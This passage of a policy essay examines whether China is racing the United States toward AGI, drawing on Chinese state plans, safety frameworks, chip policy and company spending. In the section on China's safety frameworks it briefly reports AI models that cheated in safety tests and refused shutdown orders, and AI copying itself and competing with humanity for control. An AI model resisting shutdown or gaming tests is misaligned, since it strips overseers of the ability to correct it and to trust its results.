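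The critics have interests too. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, which also funds the centre where Lu is a resident journalist. Those concerns are a reason to favour international cooperation, as the article does. But Open Philanthropy also funded the Georgetown centre and RAND, which helped shape the chip controls, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The article names these connections and criticises the resulting policies, so the funder evidently did not dictate its conclusions.

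In Washington, the people who use the race claim and the people who believe it can be different. In the worked example earlier, a government's decision depends partly on c, a private gain from racing, and p, its estimate of the chance that China will hold back. A company with a large c can lobby to lower the government's p. The officials who then vote for more computing, or against a safety bill, may be sincere, but the company's profits are part of the reason they believe what they do. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review, finds a similar mixture. It attributes the framing largely to officials and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security, while the critics it covers argue that Chinese capabilities are exaggerated and point to commercial interests.

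For most of the period since 2017, public records cannot separate sincere fear from salesmanship, because both produced the same testimony. The two should lead to different statements only when the speaker's interest changes. Zuckerberg's notes are useful for this reason, and so is Altman's failure to produce evidence when officials asked. A larger test came in September 2026, when Amodei and Musk, who had both built companies on the promise of getting ahead, called for slower development. By 14 September Trump was answering that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If he had only been repeating what AI executives wanted to hear, he might have softened when some of the most prominent ones did. But many other companies, including Nvidia and Meta, still gained from building quickly, so he may have been listening to them instead.

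## Chinese state documents

Whether the US and China are in an AI race depends on what Beijing is trying to do. The Chinese government has published many documents about its aims since 2017, including two national plans for AI, a five-year plan, a safety framework that it updates every year, a speech by Xi Jinping and an article by his minister of state security. Most are about economic growth. Several also describe a contest between countries, but AGI hardly appears in them.

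### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, two months after DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie. The plan's opening paragraph, as translated in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), lists building "China's first-mover advantage" in AI as one of the plan's purposes. That phrase is the closest these documents come to the language of a race.

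The planners gave several reasons for wanting that advantage. They called AI "a new focus of international competition" and said "the world's major developed countries" were using it to strengthen their economies and protect their security. They did not name the United States in that passage, though the Obama White House had published two AI strategy papers the previous October. They also called AI "a new engine of economic development" and hoped it would help with an ageing population, pollution, medical care and the courts. They said it would let officials "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" early enough to keep public order.

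Most of the numerical targets concern the size of an industry. The core AI industry should exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when China should be the world's main centre of AI innovation. This is plainly an ambition to lead the world, but China could later lose that lead, so the target is a poor match for the decisive strategic advantage that Americans fear. Xi said in July 2026 that China's "core smart economy industries" were already worth at least 1 trillion yuan. If he was counting the same industries, China met the 2030 size target four years early without gaining new power over anyone.

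The 2017 plan came five years before the first broad American controls on advanced chips, so those controls cannot have caused China's initial wish to compete. They may have changed its attitude to foreign technology. The planners admitted in 2017 that China lagged in high-end chips, core algorithms and basic theory, but they still hoped to "optimize the allocation of innovative resources on a global scale". Later texts describe the same gaps as a danger.

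### AI Plus and what its targets count

Xi described the newer approach to the Politburo in April 2025, asking for self-reliance and for "application-oriented development", which means putting AI to use (Xinhua, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI*, 2025). Four months later the State Council turned the second request into AI Plus (*Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, State Council, 2025). The initiative covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and sets an adoption target of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

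In the State Council's Chinese text, these figures refer to 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率, roughly "the adoption rate of new-generation smart terminals, intelligent agents and the like", not to the share of the economy that will use AI. A smart terminal is a device with AI built in, such as a phone, car or watch, and an agent is a program that carries out tasks for its user. The targets do not specify whether the percentage is of people, households, companies or devices, and "and the like" could cover other products.

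China's progress depends heavily on what the target counts. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that more than 500 million people in China, or about 36 per cent of the population, had used AI products by June. If the target counts people who use AI, China was about halfway there in June, with 18 months left. If owning a new phone with an AI assistant is enough, most of the increase will come from people replacing their old phones.

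Local governments are already trying to beat the targets. In December 2025, Chongqing's government promised to pass 70 per cent in 2026, a year early, and 80 per cent in 2027. The central government has published no comparable figure for AGI that local governments could try to beat.

The State Council's statement of aims for AI Plus mentions no foreign rival. The plan could still be competitive, because selling AI widely is also a way to gain influence. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng openly argues for seeking influence this way. He wants Beijing to use "state subsidies, financial support, diplomatic pressure" to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Di is an academic giving advice, but much of it would fit under international cooperation, one of the six fields of AI Plus. A government could follow all of his advice without caring who reaches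 AGI first.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

In March 2026, China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. Paul Triolo finds the new plan more concerned with security than its predecessor, which officials drafted before the chip controls and the generative AI boom. The new plan calls for "decisive breakthroughs in key core technologies" and for better high-end processors. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks the controls also explain some passages on pooling the country's data centres so that scarce chips do not sit idle.

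Washington restricted chips and Beijing put more effort into doing without them, so this is good evidence of a spiral. It is weak evidence of misperception, though, because Chinese planners were right that the United States wanted to hold their industry back. Chinese governments have wanted independence from foreign technology for decades, and the controls made that goal more urgent.

Much of the plan's language is military. Chorzempa quotes its calls to "storm heavily fortified positions" and to win "the strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition", and compares them with the Trump administration's AI action plan, which seeks "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Chinese officials have used military metaphors for harvests and steel production since Mao's time, so the call to storm positions may refer only to civilian work such as funding research.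 The plan also has military goals, which include a shift to "intelligentised" warfare, according to the defence publisher Janes.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AGI at the end of a sentence about other technologies. In the Chinese text quoted in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the planners want to encourage innovation in agents, robots and similar fields, and to 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths" for AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The contributor who quoted the Chinese found the clause concerning, but also thought that anyone who gives AGI half a sentence in 140 pages probably doesn't understand what it would mean.

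The term was not new. The 2017 plan lists it as a research topic, and in April 2023 the Politburo said China should attach importance to developing AGI. A reply to the same post argues that the term's inclusion in a five-year plan carries more weight, because those plans set the country's main priorities and officials' promotions usually depend on them. Johanna Costigan, an editor of the DigiChina collection, notes that the government's annual work report, published the same month, left AGI out. She concludes that Beijing regards it as worth pursuing over several years but not as urgent. The planners' wording supports her conclusion, since they demanded "decisive breakthroughs" in core technologies such as chips but asked researchers to "explore" paths to AGI.

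### The safety frameworks

China's cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the internet regulator, has described the dangers of advanced AI in some detail every year since 2024. Its 2025 AI Safety Governance Framework warned of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" that could let AI acquire resources, copy itself and end up "competing with humanity for control", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). Many Americans who worry about superintelligence would share these concerns. A government that wanted above all to develop advanced AI first might be expected to play them down.

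The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), credits research institutes and companies as well as government bodies with the drafting. According to a Korean article, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, the new version discusses models that cheated in safety tests and refused orders to shut down. It recommends that every AI agent have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and that a human approve any risky action.

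This safety document presents the United States as a hazard. According to OhmyNews, one clause lists supply disruptions caused by "some countries'" export controls among the risks inherent in AI, next to technical faults. An appendix lists a country's right not to have to take sides as one of the principles of trustworthy AI. The framework also covers threats to the state's ideology. OhmyNews concludes that Americans worry about AI escaping human control, while Beijing worries about it escaping the order of state and society.

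In the model by Roussel and colleagues described earlier, a moratorium may require both governments to sufficiently fear catastrophe. The frameworks are better evidence of Chinese concern than anything in that paper, but they come from a standards committee. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group also notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying AI models. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) study China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. They judge that some of its founders are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but they think the government backs it mostly to gain a place in international discussions and that the government's immediate priority is growth.

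### Xi in Shanghai and Chen in Beijing

Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 was his longest public statement on AI to a foreign audience. In the full text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he mentions the United States once, as the place where scholars first proposed the idea of AI in 1956. He calls AI "a new engine of world economic growth" and a "trusted tool for humanity", and says nothing about AGI or about China leading the world. He only hints at American policy, for example by opposing "overstretching the national security concept" and saying AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

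Xi Jinping asked for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, believes this is the first time he is known to have used that phrase about AI. She is not sure that he means the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do. The Chinese word for "controllable" can refer to political control, to cybersecurity or to using domestic technology.

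Xi's speech was aimed largely at poorer countries. He promised them 5,000 training places over five years and weather-warning systems for 30 countries. Costigan thinks that officials in Washington will dismiss the talk of equality and that Xi was not speaking to them anyway. Schaefer sees a chance for Beijing to make these countries dependent on Chinese technology, since few of them can afford the best American models.

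Chen was much blunter, writing for Chinese officials in the internet regulator's magazine. His article of 13 September 2026, whose opening Caixin reprinted, describes AI as the field where countries now chiefly compete over technology, and as a new one for strategic contests between "major powers" (全球科技竞争的主战场、大国战略博弈的新赛道, translated in Cowhig (2026), *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Chen also credits Xi with the aim of "seizing the initiative in global scientific and technological competition", which foreign guests in Shanghai had not heard.

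The Wall Street Journal reported that Chen had called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry "with the U.S.", but Chen's sentence doesn't name a country. The reporters' inference is sensible, since no other great power is close to China in AI.

Further on he becomes more specific. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」* sets out his six risks:

- political subversion through deepfakes and automated accounts
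- AI-assisted cyberattacks
- espionage and leaks of data
- other countries' monopoly on technology
- disruption of the way society is governed
- changes in warfare

He names two American systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, when discussing cyberattacks. He complains in his discussion of monopoly that unnamed countries use national security as an excuse for blacklists, technology controls and closed models. He also discusses the use of AI in the war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran.

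The six do not include the United States reaching AGI first and ruling the world. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) describes the article as mainly about political control, technological independence and foreign threats, and Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, thinks the party's greatest fear is losing its hold on politics. That fear has some basis in American writing. Chen warns that "hostile forces" will use AI to stir up opposition, and Amodei had already published his hope that every dissident would one day carry an AI as skilled as a professional revolutionary.

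Chen, too, benefits when his colleagues see many threats, because his department catches spies. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he is asking for a supervision platform, stronger security reviews and more monitoring. His account of foreign dangers deserves as much scepticism as a defence contractor's account of China.

| Text | Main goals | How a rival appears |
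|---|---|---|
| 2017 AI plan | Growth, world leadership by 2030, national security | "Major developed countries" |
| AI Plus, 2025 | Growth through adoption | Absent from the statement of aims |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026 | Growth, self-reliance, technological leadership | "Fierce international competition" |
| Safety Framework 3.0, 2026 | Human control, social and ideological order | Some countries' export controls |
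| Xi's Shanghai speech, 2026 | Growth, human control, influence abroad | An unnamed country that overstretches national security |
| Chen's article, 2026 | Party security, self-reliance, growth | "Major powers"; two American models |

References to the United States in Chinese state documents become more pointed over time, and the most common complaint is about its restrictions on technology. This evidence suggests that American policy affects Chinese plans a good deal, but mostly through what Washington has already done. The documents express no beliefs about what Americans would do with superintelligence.

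### What the Chinese term means

The argument over Beijing's interest in AGI depends partly on whether 通用人工智能 is translated as "AGI" or, more literally, as "general-purpose" AI. Costigan prefers the literal translation for the Five-Year Plan, and others have read the 2017 plan the same way. If they are right, the planners want versatile software, and Americans who see AGI in the text are reading their own ambition into it.

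William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reject this reading. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat, they say their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably. They conclude that "both sides are talking the same endgame." Chinese writers often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese phrase. The phrase's history also supports them, since it was proposed for the same idea by Pei Wang, a colleague of Ben Goertzel, the researcher who popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s. Goertzel later said that he preferred Wang's word order, "general artificial intelligence", but feared that people would misunderstand the abbreviation GAI.

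On vocabulary, the stronger case is for reading 通用人工智能 as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The literal meaning of the characters is weak evidence against this reading, because "general" in the English term is just as vague and doesn't imply a machine that outperforms people at everything. When Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, says he wants to build 通用人工智能, people take him to mean AGI rather than better office software.

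But a pattern across thousands of documents cannot establish what one drafting committee meant, and officials do use the term loosely. In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued measures to promote 通用人工智能 that covered large language models, computing power, data, and uses in hospitals, finance and self-driving cars. Products already on sale would count as 通用人工智能 in that sense.

Americans would learn less than they might hope from even the more ambitious translation, "Explore development paths for AGI." It is still a modest instruction that sets no date and does not mention reaching AGI before anyone else.

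### How far to trust official texts

Chinese leaders sometimes hide an aim by no longer mentioning it. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, alarmed American officials because it aimed to replace foreign suppliers in advanced industries. By 2019 Chinese leaders had largely dropped the name from their speeches, but they kept supporting the same industries. Anyone relying on the speeches would have concluded that China had given up that aim. Silence about AGI could hide a programme in the same way, although outsiders could still look for the chips, electricity and staff that a large programme would need.

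Plans can also promise too much. Ben Murphy, a translator at the Georgetown centre, calls the latest Five-Year Plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics". The 2017 targets set the size an industry should reach but not what the government will spend on it. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes the Five-Year Plan's phrase "extraordinary measures", which could mean a vast programme or a modest subsidy. Rules that come with money are more useful. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management cites a finance ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20 per cent price advantage when officials compare bids for government contracts. Companies will respond to that whatever the rhetoric in the plans.

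Readers can just as easily underestimate the plans. Jeremy Wallace, who studies China at Johns Hopkins, says that Chinese clean-energy plans tend to promise little and deliver a lot. China added 55 gigawatts of solar power in 2021 and 315 in 2025. Priorities can also grow quickly between plans. The 2021 plan mentioned commercial spaceflight once, in passing, and the 2026 plan makes it one of ten new industries to develop. Mentions of AI rose from six to 52 between the two plans. The half-sentence on AGI is therefore a better guide to what Beijing wanted in early 2026 than to what it will want in 2031.

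### Does Beijing seek AGI?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke make the fullest case that China is not racing to AGI in their 2025 essay for The Wire China, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*. They say that most of China's influential policy advisers regard today's AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it, and that the leaders have not made AGI a national target. They see no sign of a huge state investment resembling the Manhattan Project. When Chinese companies caught up with Western models in 2024, the government responded by promoting adoption. In April 2025 it also passed a law to strengthen the rights of private businesses, an odd step for a state preparing a centrally run crash programme.

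Chan, the Brookings researcher, holds a similar view. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank that regards Chinese technology policy as a warning to the West, reads the Five-Year Plan the same way. Its *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing puts wide use of AI ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. The fund's agreement carries some weight because it has no obvious wish to make China look harmless.

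Hannas and Chang think China is aiming for AGI but approaching it differently. Someone looking for an American-style programme, with one laboratory and ever larger language models, could miss a Chinese effort spread across several lines of research. The state texts give this some support. The 2017 plan lists brain-inspired, autonomous and swarm intelligence among the fields where China should achieve breakthroughs by 2030, and the Five-Year Plan puts robots and agents immediately before the clause on AGI. Triolo notes that the new plan also includes exploring "ultra-large" computing clusters, which would help train the most powerful models.

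The Wire China essay has two other weaknesses. It appeared before the AGI clause and the advances of 2026, so the advisers it describes may since have changed their minds. Ó hÉigeartaigh also works on the governance of AI risk and wants Washington and Beijing to cooperate, a policy that is easier to defend if China is not racing. The evidence about leaders and spending doesn't depend on his motives, but he will probably notice reassuring facts first.

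Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "seeking AGI". Hannas and Chang mostly argue that Chinese scientists and planners want AGI eventually, while Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke mostly argue that the state has no urgent programme to get there before the Americans. The documents support both claims, but an AI race in the sense used here requires urgency. Helberg's claim that "China is racing towards AGI" would require evidence that Beijing is sacrificing other goals to get there sooner, such as by taking scarce chips from factories and hospitals and giving them to the laboratory most likely to succeed. No published plan orders any such sacrifice. If Beijing were doing this quietly, the signs would be in how Chinese companies and governments spend their money and who gets the chips.

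## Chinese spending and company behaviour

In 2026 Chinese companies are spending about a sixth as much on AI infrastructure as American ones. Most of the Chinese spending looks like ordinary business, and the clearest exceptions are in where the companies get their chips.

### Spending in 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect capital spending on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment to reach $720–740 billion this year. In January the forecast total was about $640 billion, according to Fitzgerald's quarterly tally in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

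No Chinese company's spending comes close to that of the largest US companies. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, raised its 2026 AI budget from 160 billion yuan to 200 billion in the spring, according to *字節跳動AI投資大加碼 今年資本支出將達9,300億元* from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. It was soon discussing total capital spending of 400 to 500 billion yuan, or up to US$70 billion, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (the headline is in Singapore dollars). These figures come from unnamed insiders and could change again.

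| Company | Capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| ByteDance | Up to $70 billion, under discussion |
| Tencent | About $21 billion from April to September |
| Alibaba | About $18 billion from April to September |

The American figures are full-year forecasts, while those for Tencent and Alibaba are six months of actual spending, converted at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The six-month figures combine quarterly results from Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* and AP's *Alibaba quarterly profit drops 75% as AI investment spending grows* (2026). Rhodium, a research firm, surveyed 13 Chinese companies, including Huawei and the state telecom operators, and expects Chinese AI infrastructure spending to double this year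 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), compared with about $800 billion in the United States.

Some of the money in the table has nothing to do with AI, and companies rarely publish the split. To estimate the AI share, Goldman Sachs counts nearly everything that the big American technology companies spend above their 2022 level, excludes what they build abroad and adds private firms. Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026* reports that this puts AI investment inside the United States at $581 billion, well below the usual figure of $794 billion. For Tencent, analysts in the spring expected AI to take at least 36 billion yuan of a capital budget of 90 to 100 billion. The company then spent 140 billion in the next two quarters, so that estimate is already out of date.

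The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports that a Chinese research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum thinks the usual comparison understates China's AI spending. China spends an eighth as much as the United States if only the capital spending of large technology companies is counted, but about a quarter as much, $220 billion against $840 billion, if all AI spending is counted, including $60 billion on training and running models. In a note on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Goldman Sachs estimates that by mid-2025 China's data centres had 60 per cent of the installed capacity of America's, because they cost much less to build and the state pays for many of them.

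Data-centre capacity is a poor guide to who can train the best model, because it includes ordinary servers that store photographs and process payments. Total AI spending is useful for judging how widely a country will use the technology. The most important comparison for an AI race is the narrowest one, how many advanced chips a single developer has, because a frontier model requires a great many. China is furthest behind on this measure.

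The two countries' companies otherwise behave much alike. Rhodium calculates that the free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, meaning the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Over the same period the free cash flow of five American giants fell from $191 billion to $14 billion. Both groups are spending heavily on data centres in the expectation that demand will catch up. That they do so under very different governments suggests a shared commercial motive, though both could also be responding to the same talk of a race.

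### Where the revenue comes from

Rhodium estimates that all Chinese AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report. This is less than 8 per cent of what the Chinese companies are spending on infrastructure. Chan told The New York Times that the companies look as if they are on a "treadmill that's speeding up" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *China's AI financing gap*).

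The tech giants can pay for AI from their other businesses. ByteDance earned about $50 billion in 2025, largely from advertising, and uses its short-video app Douyin to promote Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, which has more than 300 million monthly users. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reports that AI spending reduced the company's profit to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, even though revenue rose by around 30 per cent. Alibaba rents out computing power. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that its AI cloud revenue grew by 53 per cent to 61 billion yuan in the September quarter. Alibaba wants $100 billion a year from AI and cloud services within five years.

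The start-ups have no such cushion. According to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) earns more than 60 per cent of its revenue by installing models on its customers' own machines, and MiniMax earns about 70 per cent from developers abroad who pay to use its models over the internet. Moonshot sells its Kimi models to consumers and to companies that run AI agents. DeepSeek earns most of its income from businesses that pay for access to its models, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors to expect hundreds of millions of dollars from them this year. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which draws on leaked minutes of that meeting, adds that DeepSeek once considered closing its consumer products because it put so little effort into them.

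### Free models and falling prices

Several of these companies release their best models for free. Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, attributes this to competition, not a national strategy. Alibaba released its Qwen models so that people would rent its cloud to run them, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its technology. Open weights also help little-known companies sell abroad, because a foreign customer that won't send its data to a Chinese server can run the model on its own servers.

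Local governments also encourage open releases. Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, pays a company 1 million yuan for releasing a model openly and 5 million yuan for a product that factories can use, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. Alibaba spends 1 million yuan on equipment every few minutes, so the reward can't explain its decision to release models openly, though it may matter more to a small start-up. The larger payment for factory software shows that the city values it more than open models.

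Chinese companies' open releases are good evidence that they aren't guarding a lead today, but much weaker evidence of what they would do with one. Someone who expected the first AGI to confer a decisive strategic advantage would not publish its weights, but a company that is behind loses little by publishing its models, because the leaders already have better ones. Liang has told investors that DeepSeek will probably keep its most advanced models open.

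Competition at home has a similar effect. A handful of independent start-ups survived the "hundred-model war" of 2023, when Chinese companies rushed out rival chatbots. Global Neighbours' *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* describes these survivors as looking for the power to charge more. Zhipu has raised prices three times while demand still exceeded supply. DeepSeek instead made a 75 per cent discount on V4 Pro permanent, which leaves its output text about 35 times cheaper than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Early in 2026 Alibaba seemed ready to put profit first, but by August it had released the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, its first such release for its largest class of model. The Business Times' *Alibaba's revenue climbs 9% in testament to China's AI boom* calls this a return to a race for users over profit.

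DeepSeek's first outside fundraising is a good test of the commercial explanation, which predicts that companies respond to domestic competitors. Liang had refused investors for years, but he changed his mind after rivals began hiring his researchers, among them Luo Fuli, who left to lead the phone maker Xiaomi's AI team. Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026) says he wanted to offer staff shares in the company, and its account of his decision does not depend on the United States.

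### Founders who want AGI

Some Chinese founders have ambitions beyond making money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, told an investors' meeting that the company put developing AGI ahead of profit, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Founders often say such things, but Liang's behaviour supports his claim. He put in about $3 billion of a $7.4 billion round himself, more than any other investor. Most outside investors had to accept no votes and lock up their money for five years. A founder who mainly wanted a quick return would have offered investors better terms and found something to sell to the chatbot's loyal users.

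DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in developing AGI, according to the news site Semafor. Zhipu plans to spend the proceeds of a stock market listing in China on pursuing AGI. American Affairs reports that the heads of Zhipu and Moonshot both say their mission is to reach AGI by scaling up language models, which is the dominant view in San Francisco. It is therefore wrong to say that Chinese AI companies only build applications and that none are interested in AGI.

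These companies still might not be racing by the definition used here. Liang says China trails the United States by 6 to 18 months (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). He puts DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind and wants to narrow the gap to 3 to 6 months (Dinheiro Vivo, *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China face aos EUA*, a Portuguese report on the minutes). That target would still leave DeepSeek behind, but it may be all he thinks possible, since the company has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips and, by his estimate, a twentieth of the computing power of the leading American companies.

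Liang may also be unusual among Chinese founders. In an interview in afraw's *Topology of "China AI"*, an anonymous engineer at a large Chinese technology company describes most of them as businesspeople looking for market openings, much like American founders. He counts Liang among a small, newer group motivated by the technology itself. He is a single anonymous source, but he isn't trying to promote a policy to either government.

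### What the state pays for

The Chinese state is spending heavily on AI through many channels. Its National AI Industry Investment Fund has 60 billion yuan and requires provinces to add their own money. In January 2025, the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of funding for AI. Many cities issue computing vouchers, which typically cover 30 to 60 per cent of a company's cost of renting computing power to train a model. Hangzhou offers vouchers worth up to $1.1 million each, and Shanghai pays 80 per cent of training fees.

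Over the past decade, government venture funds have put $912 billion into industries that Beijing considers strategic, including AI, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI. Private investors cluster in the rich coastal cities, while government funds also invest in poorer regions and tend to back firms that have produced less software. A state in a hurry to build AGI would be more likely to concentrate its money on the few strongest laboratories, though spreading it may be sensible regional policy.

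The largest commitment is to infrastructure. Goldman Sachs says that planners intend to invest 2 trillion yuan in a national computing network between 2026 and 2030. That is 400 billion yuan a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Chinese GDP, close to the share of American GDP that the Manhattan Project took at its height. The two projects are similar only in size. The network, which began in 2022 as "Eastern Data, Western Computing", links eight regional hubs so that a company in Shanghai can use a data centre in Inner Mongolia, where land and power are cheap. It serves hospitals and shopping sites as well as laboratories.

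Beijing has not concentrated its best chips and researchers in one organisation. American Affairs concludes that the central government has not yet chosen a single approach to AI and is letting several run at once, while provinces bid against each other for companies. Spreading chips and researchers this way would hinder any attempt to reach AGI quickly. ByteDance may spend $70 billion this year, much of it on computing for chatbots, video tools and agents. DeepSeek, whose founder says he wants AGI above everything else, told investors that it "simply can't afford to train the largest models".

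Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that the national AI fund had discussed leading the fundraising but in the end invested about $150 million, or 2 per cent of the total. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* adds that the fund is the only outside investor to have kept its voting rights. Its investment is too small to outvote Liang or pay for a crash programme, but it does let the government see what DeepSeek is doing.

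### Chinese chips

The Chinese state is most willing to impose burdens on companies in the semiconductor sector. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* finds that chipmaking gets more state support than any other layer of the AI industry, and Rhodium expects any further state-led investment to go to chips rather than frontier AI labs.

The best evidence is China's response after Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in December 2025. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, even though Chinese laboratories were desperate for computing power. Companies needed government approval to buy the chips. Graylin cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, suggesting that Nvidia had still sold no H200s in China months later. Rhodium reports that access became easier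 later in 2026, with shipments from August.

Other measures also favour Chinese chips. Beijing's city government refunds 40 per cent of the cost of Chinese-made computing power and 30 per cent of the cost of foreign-made computing power. The national government has pressed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them, and DeepSeek's V4 runs on Huawei chips. Alibaba plans to spend about 70 per cent of its chip budget on Chinese products. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reports that ByteDance is shifting more of its budget to Chinese chips, both to reduce its political risk and to respond to Beijing's call. ByteDance has also agreed to buy millions of chips from the American company Qualcomm, so it is not boycotting American suppliers.

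Beijing was turning away better chips during a shortage, which hurt its own AI companies. This makes much more sense if it expected Washington to cut off the supply again, as Washington had with the H20 in 2025. Protecting a young industry from imports, an old development policy that doesn't depend on rivalry, could also explain all of this, but less well. The goal of "independent and controllable" AI, which MERICS describes as a response to American controls, is therefore the strongest evidence that rivalry shapes what China does.

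Beijing's limits on H200 purchases are poor evidence for an AI race. A government trying to reach AGI before the Americans would have let its laboratories buy every H200 that Nvidia would ship. Beijing instead accepted slower progress in models in return for a more secure supply of hardware. Helberg's claim that China is racing to AGI requires nearly the opposite sacrifice. Beijing may be preparing for a race lasting decades, in which the country with its own chips wins, but almost any industrial policy would be consistent with a race that has no deadline.

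Beijing also restricts travel. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or that Washington might detain them. Commercial motives can't explain this, because a start-up with foreign customers and investors would want its people to travel. Beijing is treating its researchers as a national asset, which is also how Americans describe theirs.

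### The case that the Party directs the companies

Many American analysts think a Chinese company's motives hardly matter, because the Party can overrule them. In May 2025 the intelligence firm Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt set up after his AI commission, published a report on what they called a state-directed campaign to dominate AI. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (Antonio-Vila, 2025) describes their evidence, including more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024. Strider's chief executive, Greg Levesque, said the Chinese saw the contest as existential and were "hell-bent on being number one".

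The state did drive much of that building. A July 2025 press report, reprinted by The Lowdown Blog (2025), also contrasts American data centres, which companies like Google and Meta paid for, with Chinese ones, in which the government played a major part. The 250 sites were spread across every region, which suits provincial officials who want something to show for their term in office, but not a race to AGI. The balance has since shifted towards companies, and ByteDance's possible budget for 2026 alone is about seven times the national AI fund.

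The evidence about motive is weaker still. Ylli Bajraktari, the think tank's president, said that whoever comes first will set the rules for everyone. He then said he thought that "in the Chinese mindset, this is a zero-sum game as well", but cited no Chinese evidence in that remark. He may have good sources that he didn't mention to reporters, but he seems to be projecting his own view of AI onto Beijing.

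Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, that any Chinese company can serve as an instrument of state power. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation to help the security services, and the Party's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to pass commercial advances on to the army. He admits that "practical friction" slows this down, but says no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse a request.

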